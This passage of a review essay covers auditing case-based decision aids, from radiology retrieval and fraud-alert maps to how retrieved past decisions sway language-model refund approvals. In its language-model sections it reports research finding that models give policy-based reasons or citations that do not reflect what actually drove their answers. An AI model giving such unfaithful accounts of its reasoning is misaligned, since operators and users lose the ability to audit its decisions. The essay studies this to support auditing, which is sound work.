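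Newer studies of lung scans are smaller or harder to interpret. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial retrieval software with two radiology residents. The abstract reports 53.6 per cent accuracy with the software and 35.7 per cent without it. But the two figures come from different sets of 14 patients, and the residents could choose whether to use the software on the set with the higher figure. When they used the software to reread the 14 scans they had first read without it, their combined score rose from 10 to 13 correct out of 28. The increase came entirely from one resident and was not statistically significant.

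The same study shows why usefulness and accuracy should be measured separately. A senior radiologist rated the software's results as relevant to the diagnosis for 27 of 28 scans. Of the 24 scans that showed disease, only 16 had a top result that shared a visible pattern with the area the radiologist had marked. Poor matches may still have been helpful because the results came with reference information, so the relevance rating can't be used to check the matches. When the residents used the software, its top result failed to match in 16 of 61 readings. Counting how often they set these results aside would have measured error detection.

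*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* reports much larger gains. Three novices scored 18, 28 and 44 per cent when they read 50 CT scans without help, and 84, 82 and 90 per cent two months later with retrieval software. The software also included a textbook and let readers filter diseases by clinical information such as smoking status, so the similar scans may account for only part of the improvement. A novice who scores 18 per cent alone can also improve greatly just by accepting the software's suggestions.

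The pattern is similar for AI support in general. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 skin cancer studies, which found that AI support made clinicians more accurate, with the largest gains among non-dermatologists. The people who benefit most from an aid are often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

### Why the results differ

Information overload could explain why the readers stopped opening similar skin photographs, but it doesn't explain why, in the fourth apartment experiment, seeing the weights of just two features made unwarned participants worse at correcting the mistake. A better explanation may be that some displays draw attention away from the case itself. Several of Chen and colleagues' participants said that coloured words in a biography led them to scan the colours instead of reading, whereas with similar cases they could read the whole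 biography first. This would also explain why, in the third apartment experiment, seeing the weights didn't make people worse at correcting the mistake if they had already estimated the price. An aid could therefore ask doctors for their own decision first.

A more basic problem is that the nearest cases tend to support a prediction even when it is wrong, because the prediction is based on them. If an aid chooses between two outcomes by a majority vote of the five nearest cases, at least three of them will support every wrong prediction. A doctor who checks whether the cases agree with the advice will therefore always find that most do. In Chen and colleagues' study, a separate model made the predictions, so its record on the neighbours could reveal a weakness. A nearest-neighbour aid can provide the same information by predicting each displayed case from the rest of the case base and showing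 whether the prediction was right. It can also show the nearest case for each outcome, as Liu and colleagues did with their neutral examples, even if users rate that display as less convincing.

Knowing the subject clearly helps people resist wrong advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. In five of the eight cases where Chen and colleagues' participants gave up a correct answer about income for the AI's wrong one, they said they had little idea of the answer themselves. In the skin study, the least experienced readers changed 26.0 per cent of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice, while experts changed 14.7 per cent, but the faulty AI misled experts too. Fraud analysts and child-welfare screeners may do better with cases from their own work, but they may still not know what a weight should be.

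Convincing neighbours seem the most serious of these problems for auditing. Developers can simplify a cluttered display and hospitals can train their staff, but a display that shows only the cases behind a prediction will support that prediction even when it is wrong.

### Planting a wrong weight

A direct test of auditing would give people an aid with a similarity weight that the researchers know is wrong, and see whether they find it. None of these experiments did that. Adebayo and colleagues came closest, but their participants had no similarity weights to inspect. For the hospital aid, the experiment could work like this:

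1. Create simulated patients whose outcomes follow a known rule that doctors would accept as medically sensible. Suppose the best weights on age, oxygen shortfall and past admissions are then 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.
2. Make a faulty copy of the aid with equal weights. Choose 40 patients so that the faulty aid gives wrong advice on eight of them and the sound aid is right about all 40.
3. Randomly give each doctor the sound aid or the faulty one, with one of three displays: the advice alone, the advice with the nearest cases, or the advice with the nearest cases and the weights. Everyone sees the same 40 patients, and the advice depends only on which aid they have.
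4. Record each doctor's decisions. Then ask whether she would report a problem with the aid and, if so, which feature has the wrong weight and whether it is too high or too low.
5. Tell all the doctors that one weight may be wrong, let them look through the patients again, and repeat the question.

The patient at (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) from the earlier example could be one of the eight. The sound aid matches this patient with Patient B and advises admission, while the faulty aid matches them with Patient A and advises discharge. A doctor who sees the cases can notice that Patient A's oxygen shortfall was only 0.3. If she admits the patient despite the faulty aid's advice, she has caught a wrong decision. If she also reports that the aid gives oxygen too little weight, she has identified the fault. A doctor who rejects all eight wrong recommendations but thinks the error is in the weight for age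 has protected these patients without identifying the fault.

The group with the sound aid is essential, because doctors might say that oxygen should count for more whatever its weight is. Psychologists often measure this kind of detection with

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of people who report the fault when it exists, $F$ is the share who report it when it doesn't, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. If 60 per cent of doctors with the faulty aid say that oxygen's weight is too low, and 50 per cent of those with the sound aid say the same, $d'$ is only 0.25. If just 10 per cent of the second group say so, it is 1.53. A value of zero would mean that the doctors couldn't tell the two aids apart.

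The last step separates two reasons for failure. Doctors who find the fault only after the warning can understand the weights but had no reason to suspect them, so a hospital could help by scheduling regular checks. Those who still can't find it need a different display or a technical auditor.

Researchers should also plant a more obvious fault, such as a large weight on a patient's locker number. Doctors would probably find this more easily, as some of Chen and colleagues' participants objected to the use of gender. If doctors caught the locker number but missed the wrong weight on oxygen, that would suggest that seeing the weights helps them notice irrelevant features but not relevant features that are weighted wrongly.

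The experiment would need about 360 doctors, slightly more than the 302 readers Tschandl and colleagues recruited online. Two aids and three displays make six groups. Each group would need about 60 doctors to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if 10 per cent reported the fault in one group and 30 per cent in another.

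## Can professionals use case comparisons and correct them?

Child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county rejected a display of similar past cases that researchers had designed for them, but fraud analysts at a Dutch bank found a similar display useful. The displays addressed different questions, and neither let users correct a bad match.

### Why the screeners said no

Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 child welfare screeners and supervisors in a county that was introducing a model to score a child's risk of removal from home within two years. The model used 461 features and gave scores from 1 to 20. Screening teams spend five to ten minutes on each report of suspected abuse, deciding whether the county should investigate. *Sibyl*, the resulting paper, describes five displays designed to accompany the score. One showed the most similar past cases, with timelines of each child's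 referrals, investigations and removals. It weighted all factors equally when selecting those cases.

The screeners feared that this display would lead to poor decisions. They said their work discourages judging a case by the outcomes of cases that seem similar, because this can cause bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if screeners send investigators to a family because a similar family had a child removed, the investigators may find grounds for removal that they would also have found in many other homes, and the removal would then make the match look right.

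Zytek and colleagues left the display out of their formal tests, but county officials still thought it could help them investigate unusual predictions afterwards. Equal weights would make it less useful for that. Many of the model's features had a weight at or near zero, so the display could match two children on factors that hardly affected their scores. Better weights would fix this, but they wouldn't address the screeners' objection to any reliance on past cases.

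Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a similar tool had been in use for years, had the same objection. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten design ideas with 12 call screeners and supervisors. The workers were uneasy about drawing conclusions from similar historical cases but strongly favoured ideas that would give them more understanding and control and a way to give feedback.

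In the formal test of Sibyl, 13 screeners found a list of each factor's contribution to the score helpful in 91.8 per cent of their case analyses. Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that the screeners used the list to correct the model's logic. When screeners thought a score was wrong, they tended to ignore it. But some of their comments were the kind an auditor needs. Of the 12 explanations they gave for distrusting a score, two were that the model had weighted factors wrongly and three were that it had missed a key fact. None of the five displays let a screener send such an objection to the people who maintained the model.

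### A map of similar alerts

At the Dutch bank, a model flags suspicious transactions and analysts check the alerts. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, designed a map that places an alert among similar past transactions, coloured by whether they turned out to be fraudulent or legitimate. If most of the transactions near it were false alarms, the new alert may be one too. Analysts use the past cases to judge the model's reliability, whereas the screeners would have used them to judge a family.

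The map depends on what counts as similar. Weerts and colleagues compared four distance functions, all based on

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(a_j - b_j)^2}$$

Two of them use SHAP values as weights, and a third compares the SHAP values themselves. The SHAP method divides a model's score for one case among that case's features.

Suppose a model treats any scaled amount above 0.5 as suspicious. A new alert has an amount of 0.51 and an account age of 0.2. Past transaction X has values of 0.49 and 0.2, and past transaction Y has 0.9 and 0.3. The SHAP values for amount and account age are 0.4 and 0.1 for both the alert and Y, but −0.3 and 0.1 for X. Across all transactions, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.1 for amount and 0.3 for account age.

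| Distance function | What it compares | Weights | Distance to X | Distance to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature values | amount, account age | 1, 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| SHAP values | contributions to the score | 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Globally weighted features | amount, account age | 0.1, 0.3 (average importance) | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Locally weighted features | amount, account age | 0.4, 0.1 (importance for this alert) | 0.01 | 0.25 |

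X looks almost identical to the alert, but the model treated it differently because its amount was just below the threshold. Only the SHAP distance picks Y, which the model flagged for the same reasons as the alert.

Weerts and colleagues first tested the map with a simulated analyst. They trained a random forest on older data and used it to flag newer cases. The simulated analyst estimated the chance that each alert was correct as the weighted share of its neighbours that were fraudulent, with each neighbour weighted by 1 divided by its distance from the alert. With one fraudulent neighbour at a distance of 0.1 and two legitimate ones at 0.5 and 1, the estimate is 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77, although only a third of the neighbours are fraudulent.

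On the bank's data and two of three public datasets, these estimates were mostly better than the model's own confidence at ranking correct alerts above false ones. On the third, a set of census records, they were worse on average. The SHAP distance worked best on every dataset except one about customers leaving a company. On two datasets, including the bank's, the analyst typically needed at least 20 neighbours to beat the model.

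The simulated analyst is only a formula, so this result shows that the map contains useful information, but it doesn't show that people can extract it. Four real analysts then tried the display and rated it, on average, 5.64 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.96 for what was apparently ease of use. Weerts and colleagues did not measure whether the display helped the analysts handle alerts more accurately. They expect the map to help most with cases where an analyst has no strong intuition yet, but in those cases she is also least able to question a match.

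The SHAP distance also makes matches harder to question. Y doesn't look much like the alert, so an analyst can't check the match by comparing the two transactions. And she sees only what the model flags, so if a wrong weight causes the model to miss a type of fraud, she gets no alert to investigate.

### Changing a weight or a case

The most direct way to correct a case comparison is to change a feature weight, which requires knowing which feature produced the match. *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems* (Bach and Mork, 2020) presents displays for this purpose, developed in a collaboration between AI and public-health researchers. For each retrieved case, three bar charts show its similarity to the query on each feature, the feature's weight, and the product of the two.

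*On the Explanation of Similarity* demonstrates its charts on the records of 768 women, some with diabetes. Two retrieved cases had similarities of 0.62 and 0.60, but the first matched the query mainly on glucose, while body mass index counted for more in the second. A specialist who thinks glucose should have more weight can see which match the change would favour. However, the charts are meant for system developers, and the paper reports no user study. *Explainable artificial intelligence for breast cancer* (2019) describes a display of the characteristics that patients share. Medical experts found the display interesting because it explained why cases were similar.

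Changing a weight affects every patient. Suppose a doctor using the hospital aid from the earlier examples raises the weight on oxygen shortfall from one third to 0.8 and lowers the other two weights to 0.1. Her own patient now correctly matches Patient B, who went to a ward. But another patient, at (0.5, 0.6, 0.2), now matches Patient B as well. His distance to Patient A rises from 0.1 to 0.24 and his distance to Patient B falls from 0.27 to 0.22, so his advice changes from discharge to admission. If his oxygen is always low because of a chronic lung disease, the correction has made his advice worse.

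Correcting a single case has a narrower effect. One of the oldest methods of case-base maintenance, the upkeep of stored cases, is one Dennis Wilson published in 1972. It deletes every case whose outcome differs from that of most of its three nearest neighbours. This removes many recording errors, but also rare cases that are correct. In 1995 Barry Smyth and Mark Keane proposed that before deleting a case, people check which problems only that case can solve. If a hospital has a record of just one patient with carbon monoxide poisoning, deleting it would leave the next such patient with only misleading matches.

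The right repair depends on what is wrong. If a clerk typed 20 days instead of 12, someone should correct the number. If the hospital admitted Patient B only because nobody could look after him at home, his record is accurate, and deleting it would hide the fact that the tool has no feature for support at home. The developer should add one. If an algorithm learned the weights, the developer also has to retrain it, because deleting a case removes it from future comparisons but doesn't undo its effect on the weights.

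### Choosing what to compare

Sometimes no fixed set of weights is right, because users want to compare different things at different times. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a tool that searches for past biopsy images similar to a new one. A pathologist can crop the image to the part that matters, pick good examples from the results, or move a slider to see more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands.

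The sliders let people use part of an embedding even if they can't interpret its individual numbers. Pathologists label images by whether they contain fused glands, and a simple classifier finds the direction $v$ in the embedding that separates the two groups. Setting the slider to 0.5 changes the query's embedding from $q$ to $q + 0.5v$, and the system retrieves the images nearest to the new point. About 20 labelled images gave nearly the same direction as the full set.

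The controls worked as intended, returning results that showed the desired feature more strongly. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from a refined search rated on a seven-point scale how strongly the feature appeared. Cropping raised the average rating from 2.8 to 5.3, picking examples raised it from 2.8 to 4.6, and the sliders raised it from 2.6 to 5.4.

Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images on which earlier diagnoses had conflicted, using SMILY for three and an ordinary list of similar images for the other three. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7), and SMILY itself as more capable (6 against 4.7) and much more benevolent (5.8 against 2.6). Their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools, although the study was too small to detect a subtle change.

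Some pathologists also used the controls to test the algorithm. When it returned irrelevant images, they guessed which part of the biopsy was responsible, cropped it out and searched again. If the irrelevant images disappeared, the guess was probably right. Users can run this test without seeing the weights, and it helps them tell whether the algorithm made a mistake or detected something they had missed. But the correction applies only to the user's own search, so the fault remains in the algorithm when the next pathologist uses it.

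### Rejecting a prototype

Lasting corrections require changing the model. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, present ProtoPDebug, which lets a user correct a network like ProtoPNet in repeated rounds:

1. For each prototype, the user sees the training images that match it most strongly.
2. She marks matches that rely on something irrelevant as forbidden, for one class or for all of them. She can also mark good ones to keep.
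3. The system saves the relevant patches and retrains the network. It adds a penalty when a prototype responds to a forbidden patch and another when a prototype fails to respond to an approved one.
4. The user inspects the new prototypes and stops when she finds nothing wrong.

The repetition matters because a network can replace one false clue with another. In a test on five bird species, a user rejected a prototype that showed tree branches, and the network then learned to use a chain as a clue. Over the whole test, the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The score for one species fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75.

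Bontempelli and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays, where an earlier network had detected COVID-19 partly from written marks and differences in how hospitals took the images. Debugging raised the F1 score on X-rays from other collections from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement, but the corrected model still made many mistakes.

Retraining is slow, and it doesn't guarantee that a rejected prototype stays out. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it by calculating many almost equally accurate models in advance. Their system, Proto-RSet, keeps the embedding and prototypes fixed and varies only the class weights $w$. It accepts any weights that satisfy

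$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta - L(w^*)$$

where $w^*$ is the best set of weights, $L(w^*)$ is its training error, $\theta$ is the largest error allowed, and $H$ describes how quickly the error grows as the weights change. To remove a prototype, the system looks for an acceptable set in which that prototype's weight is zero.

Suppose two prototypes each have a weight of 1, and changing the weights by $a$ and $b$ increases the error by $a^2 + ab + b^2$. If the limit on the increase is 0.8, setting only the first weight to zero is not allowed, because it adds 1. Raising the second weight to 1.5 as well reduces the increase to 0.75, so the system can remove the first prototype. In one real example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. A user who removes a prototype should therefore check which others gained weight.

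Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet with people recruited online. They added coloured squares to the training images of 100 bird species and asked participants to remove prototypes that focused on the squares. The researchers judged 27 of the model's 1,509 prototypes to be clearly faulty. The 31 participants in the analysis removed an average of 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes. Proto-RSet needed 2.1 minutes of computing time per participant, compared with 93.7 for ProtoPDebug, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

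This is good evidence that laypeople can make corrections quickly when they know what to look for. It is weaker evidence of how many people can, because the researchers excluded 20 of the 51 people who finished the task. Those 20 had found no more than two of the 27 faulty prototypes or had removed more than two prototypes from images without squares. The participants also knew that coloured squares were the problem, whereas a doctor would have to discover the fault.

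### When the correction is wrong

A user can impose a mistaken belief on a model without any visible loss of accuracy. In another test, Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 prototypes at random, and Proto-RSet maintained its accuracy on new images. Stable accuracy after a doctor removes a prototype therefore doesn't show that she was right to remove it.

A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a professional's correction was wrong either. Donnelly and colleagues used Proto-RSet to remove nine of 21 prototypes from a skin cancer model, and its accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. When they tried to remove a tenth prototype that seemed to focus on something irrelevant, the system displayed a warning that no sufficiently accurate model could do without it. They removed it anyway, and accuracy dropped to 57.9 per cent.

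They see this as protection against unreasonable changes. But a false clue that is common in the records would trigger the same warning, because a model that uses the clue predicts those records well. When Proto-RSet refuses to remove a prototype, the developer should therefore test that prototype on images from another hospital. Proto-RSet also can't repair the embedding, so the remaining prototypes may still respond to the same clue.

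Cai and colleagues warn about confirmation bias. A pathologist who suspects a severe cancer can keep refining her search until similar images with that diagnosis fill the screen, then treat those images as evidence for her suspicion. One participant worried about putting too much of his own interpretation into the search. An aid could reduce this risk by showing the original results next to the refined ones, along with how the mix of diagnoses has changed.

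Controls can also increase trust without improving anything. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. The higher trust ratings for SMILY may be justified, since its controls did improve the search results, but the ratings are not evidence of better diagnoses.

### Recording and retesting changes

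A hospital could let doctors propose lasting corrections without applying them immediately. Each proposal should record who made it, which patient prompted it, the old and new values, the reason, and which other patients the change should affect. For example, a doctor who wants more weight on oxygen might predict that the advice will change for patients with pneumonia but not for those with chronic lung disease. The developer could then check that prediction.

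The developer can then replay old queries with both versions and look at the patients whose advice changes. Suppose the advice changes for 60 of 2,000 patients. Doctors review these 60 records without knowing which version gave which advice. If they prefer the new advice for 35 patients and the old advice for 25, the result is inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. A split of 42 to 18 would be much stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large only about three times in 1,000. Even this improvement might not show up in overall accuracy, because the advice for the other 1,940 patients stays the same.

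Reviewers should also look at the results separately for groups such as patients with chronic lung disease, and repeat the test on patients from another hospital. The hospital should archive the old cases and weights so that it can reverse a change. Storing the version number with each recommendation would let it find the patients who received advice from a faulty version.

The hospital can't tell from replayed queries whether doctors now trust the aid too much. To test that, it could give some doctors a version with controls and others a version without them, then compare how often each group rejects wrong advice about simulated patients. The hospital should also tell the doctor who proposed a change what the review found. If the reviewers rejected her correction or haven't looked at it yet, she needs to know that the aid still uses the old weight.

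## How can the influence of past cases on a language model be checked?

A language model can also work as a case-based decision aid. A refund desk, for example, could give the model its written policy, a new request and three similar requests that its staff decided last year. Researchers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It has three steps:

1. A program called a retriever compares the new request with every case in the case base, either by shared keywords or by the distance between embeddings, and gives each case a score.
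2. It copies the highest-scoring cases into the prompt, the text the model receives, next to the policy and the request. Each case usually includes its facts and the recorded decision.
3. The model processes the whole prompt and writes a decision, often with a short reason.

This leaves two things to audit, the retrieval score and how much each case counts in the model's decision. Anyone with access to the retriever can read the score, but no number exists for how much a case counts. The model combines the words of the policy, the request and the cases using billions of learned parameters, none of which is a case weight.

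A language model may rely little on a case that the retriever scored highly. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, gave three small language models ten retrieved documents per question. They estimated each document's influence by leaving out different combinations of documents and measuring how the probability of the original answer changed. Depending on the models and the dataset, the document the retriever ranked first was not among the three most influential for 16 to 77.5 per cent of questions. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because several documents can contain the same answer. The study also used factual questions rather than requests for a decision.

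### A refund for lukewarm showers

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of past decisions by changing them and running the model again. In one of their examples, a guest renting an apartment for five nights wants money back from Airbnb because the shower has only about ten minutes of hot water. The policy, which they paraphrased, covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so the request is a close call. Without any past cases, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six runs.

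They then wrote six near-copies of the request. Under the policy, three should be refused. In one the shower head sprayed slightly sideways, in another the guests left the hot tap running for an hour, and in the third the guest complained three weeks after checkout without evidence. The other three should be approved, because in one the host cancelled the day before, in another there was no hot water in winter, and in the third there was no running water.

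| Past cases in the prompt | Recorded decision on each | Approvals in six runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| Three that deserve refusal | DENY | 0 |
| Three that deserve refusal | APPROVE | 6 |
| Three that deserve refusal | left out | 6 |
| Three that deserve approval | left out | 0 |

Changing one word after each past case, from DENY to APPROVE, switched the model from refusing every time to approving every time. More surprisingly, when the prompt contained no recorded decisions (the last two rows), the model approved the weak claims and refused the strong ones.

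The model also gave a one-sentence reason for each decision. The three reasons that Yao and colleagues print for this request refer to the policy's terms and never mention a past case. One approval is based on the rule about amenities that don't work. A refund clerk who read that reason could not tell from it that the recorded decisions had changed the result.

### Changing the recorded decisions

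The full audit has four steps:

1. Find close calls, which are requests that the model approves in 25 to 75 per cent of runs without past cases. A change in the past cases is unlikely to show up on a request that the model always approves.
2. Write near-copies of each request, some that deserve approval and some that deserve refusal.
3. Show the same near-copies with APPROVE, with DENY and with no recorded decision.
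4. Repeat the test with cases that a retriever picks from a case base.

Yao and colleagues wrote 310 requests under nine public policies, including those of Steam, eBay and Southwest Airlines, and kept the 65 on which DeepSeek's decision was close. Three people who had not written the materials checked 70 of the near-copies against the policies and agreed with the intended answer every time.

The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate for the 65 requests. Without any past cases, it was 51.5 per cent.

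| Recorded decisions | Cases that deserve approval | Cases that deserve refusal |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| left out | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Switching the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 points in the second. Yao and colleagues call the average of the two, 39.1 points, the label effect. It was positive under all nine policies and remained large when the cases appeared in a different part of the prompt. On a separate set of invented policies, letting the model reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

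The pattern in the table is somewhat reasonable. Under precedential constraint, an office that approved weaker claims should also approve a stronger one, and approvals were most common when weak claims were marked APPROVE. But the prompt told the model to apply the written criteria, and a clerk may have recorded a past decision wrongly. When the human annotators had agreed on the answer to a request, recorded decisions that matched their answer raised DeepSeek's agreement with it by 20.5 points, and decisions that contradicted it lowered agreement by 18.6 points.

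Telling the model to discount recorded decisions can reduce their influence without removing it. When Yao and colleagues added a sentence saying that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, the label effect fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points. An instruction not to rely on recorded decisions at all reduced it only to 29.1. An operator who adds such a sentence to the prompt therefore still has to measure the remaining effect.

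### Changing the facts

Yao and colleagues repeated the test with three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI, one small, one medium and one large from each company. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, changing only the facts that bear on the rule in dispute. In the first set, the outcome often depended on a different rule from the one that made the original request a close call, as when the host cancels the booking.

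The table shows changes in approval in percentage points. The label columns compare APPROVE with DENY. The facts columns compare cases that deserve approval with cases that deserve refusal, with the recorded decisions left out. "Unclear" marks results that Yao and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

| Model | Labels, first set | Labels, second set | Facts, first set | Facts, second set |
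|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 (unclear) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4 (unclear) | −3.6 (unclear) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8 (unclear) | +2.3 (unclear) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
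| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1 (unclear) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Neither of the two largest models showed a positive label effect in this comparison, and Sol moved slightly away from the recorded decisions with the second set. The recorded decisions may still have influenced the models' answers to individual requests, because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average. With the second set, APPROVE labels on balance raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

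The facts affected the decisions of all six Claude and GPT models, but in the opposite direction to the one the cases suggest. Strong claims made the new request less likely to succeed, even for the models that didn't follow the labels. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may infer from the strong claims what the new request lacks, or the strong claims may raise its standard for approval, as when ten minutes of hot water seems like a minor problem compared with a rental that has no running water. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

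Hiding the recorded decisions and showing only the facts of past cases does not solve the problem either. Sol agreed with the human annotators in 94.9 per cent of its decisions when it saw no past cases, and less often in every test that added cases without their recorded decisions.

### When a retriever chooses the cases

Near-copies are an extreme test, since few real case bases contain three of them for every request. When Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek the near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the label effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which was not a clear effect. Recorded decisions therefore seem to matter most when the match is very close, which is unfortunately the kind of match a good retriever selects.

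For the retrieval test, they put all 780 near-copies into a case base and let a keyword search pick three for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request. Reversing every recorded decision in the case base moved DeepSeek's approvals by 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. After they removed each request's own near-copies, the shift was still 15.6 points. They detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

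On requests with an agreed human answer, the two largest models agreed with that answer less often when given retrieved cases with the correct decisions than when given no cases. Agreement fell by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol. A hospital or refund desk could therefore correct every error in its case base and still get worse decisions from a strong model than it would by leaving the cases out.

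These results come from short fact sheets that the researchers wrote with an AI assistant, and nobody has yet repeated the test on an organisation's real records. The requests were also close calls, chosen because DeepSeek wavered on them. If one request in ten is a close call and the past cases don't affect the rest, a label effect of 39 points on the close calls changes the overall approval rate by about 4 points. An operator who looked only at the overall rate could easily miss the effect.

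### Why the operator can measure this and the user can't

An operator can do this audit without access to the model's weights, by changing the prompt, running the model and counting approvals. This makes this kind of influence easier for an outsider to measure than the influence of a training case. However, the audit can take many runs. The comparison in the table took 2,730 decisions for each Claude and GPT model. For a single request approved about half the time, an operator would need about 22 runs with each set of labels for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 39-point change in the approval rate, and nearly 400 with each set for a 10-point change.

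A clerk sees only one decision, made with one set of past cases. If the model approves the hot-water refund, she can't tell whether it would have done so anyway, because it approved half the time without any cases. The operator could help her by running each request several times in the background, with and without past cases. If she could see that the model approved the refund in 3 of 6 runs without past cases and 6 of 6 with them, she would know that the cases probably led to the approval, and she could then check whether they should have.

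The label swap changes all three cases together, so it doesn't show which one mattered. Deleting one case at a time can also fail to show this when two cases are nearly identical, as A and B are here. Suppose the model approves a request in 50 per cent of runs without past cases and in 80 per cent when the prompt contains case A, case B or both. Case C has no effect. Deleting any one case leaves the approval rate at 80 per cent, because A or B is still in the prompt. All three cases therefore look irrelevant, although together they raise the approval rate by 30 percentage points.

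Randl and colleagues avoid this by estimating Shapley values, which average a case's effect over every possible order of adding the cases to the prompt. In this example, A adds 30 points when it comes before B and nothing when it comes after, so its value is 15. B's value is also 15, and C's is 0. An exact calculation needs every combination of cases, 8 for three cases but 1,024 for ten, so they sample at most 100 combinations for ten documents. They warn that untrained users may misread the results, for example by treating close agreement between the retriever and the model as evidence that an answer is true.

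Asking the model to cite the cases it used would be much easier. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used factual questions to test whether such citations can be trusted. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false answer, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original answer, it had relied on memory. Depending on the model, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims they could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100 per cent of these claims, about as often as when they had used the passages.

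Automatic checks of whether a passage supported the claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart, even though the cited passage contained a different date. Deciding a refund request is different from remembering a fact, so the percentages may not carry over. But the study shows that a citation to a past case is weak evidence that the case affected the answer.

The same experiment showed a problem for any audit that plants false information. In about a quarter of the records, one model, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the false date but added the true one and wrote that the source seemed wrong. A strong model might also detect that a recorded decision contradicts the policy. That could be one reason Opus and Sol didn't follow the labels, and they might still follow a wrong decision that was harder to detect.

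### Guiding models by precedent

Some researchers want past cases to influence language models, because rules written in advance can't settle every new situation. Precedents help to show what a rule means in practice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the task of making AI models act on human values with that of constraining judges. Proposals to guide AI with precedents differ in how much of a precedent's influence a person can inspect.

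In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a way to build a public collection of cases about how an AI system should respond. For legal advice, they began with 33 questions, many from an online forum, and held workshops with 20 legal experts to find out which facts affected whether a response was appropriate. For a question from a mobile game company, one such fact was whether children played its games. GPT-4 then wrote versions of the questions that varied these facts, and the researchers planned to have members of the public rate possible responses, from refusing to answer to giving specific legal facts.

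Anyone can read the resulting cases, the experts' list of relevant facts and the public's ratings, and dispute any of them. The collection is separate from any model, so correcting it doesn't require retraining. But the collection records only what a model should do, so an auditor would still need to test whether a model that received these cases followed them.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) goes further by making the use of each case explicit. In one of its tasks, moderators decide whether to keep or remove a Reddit comment. The system retrieves 15 similar past comments, and a person or a language model marks each as "precedent" or "doesn't apply". The comments marked "precedent" then determine the decision. If moderators had removed all of them, the new comment is removed too.

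For four of the five groups tested, this matched the group's own judgements better than applying written rules did. The improvement was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people marked the cases and 20.8 to 32.9 points when a language model marked them. The binding step seems to have mattered, because in those four groups, people who saw the same cases but could decide freely did no better than people with written rules. In the fifth group, only the free version helped.

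Here people can read each case's weight, because a case either counts or doesn't. A moderator who disagrees with one mark can change it and see whether the decision changes. The language model also assesses each past case in a separate prompt, so one case can't affect how the model marks another. Moderators still can't see why the model marked a case as a precedent. The prompt includes the past decision as well as the facts, so the decision could affect the mark. An operator could test this with Yao and colleagues' method, by reversing the past decision and checking whether the mark changes.

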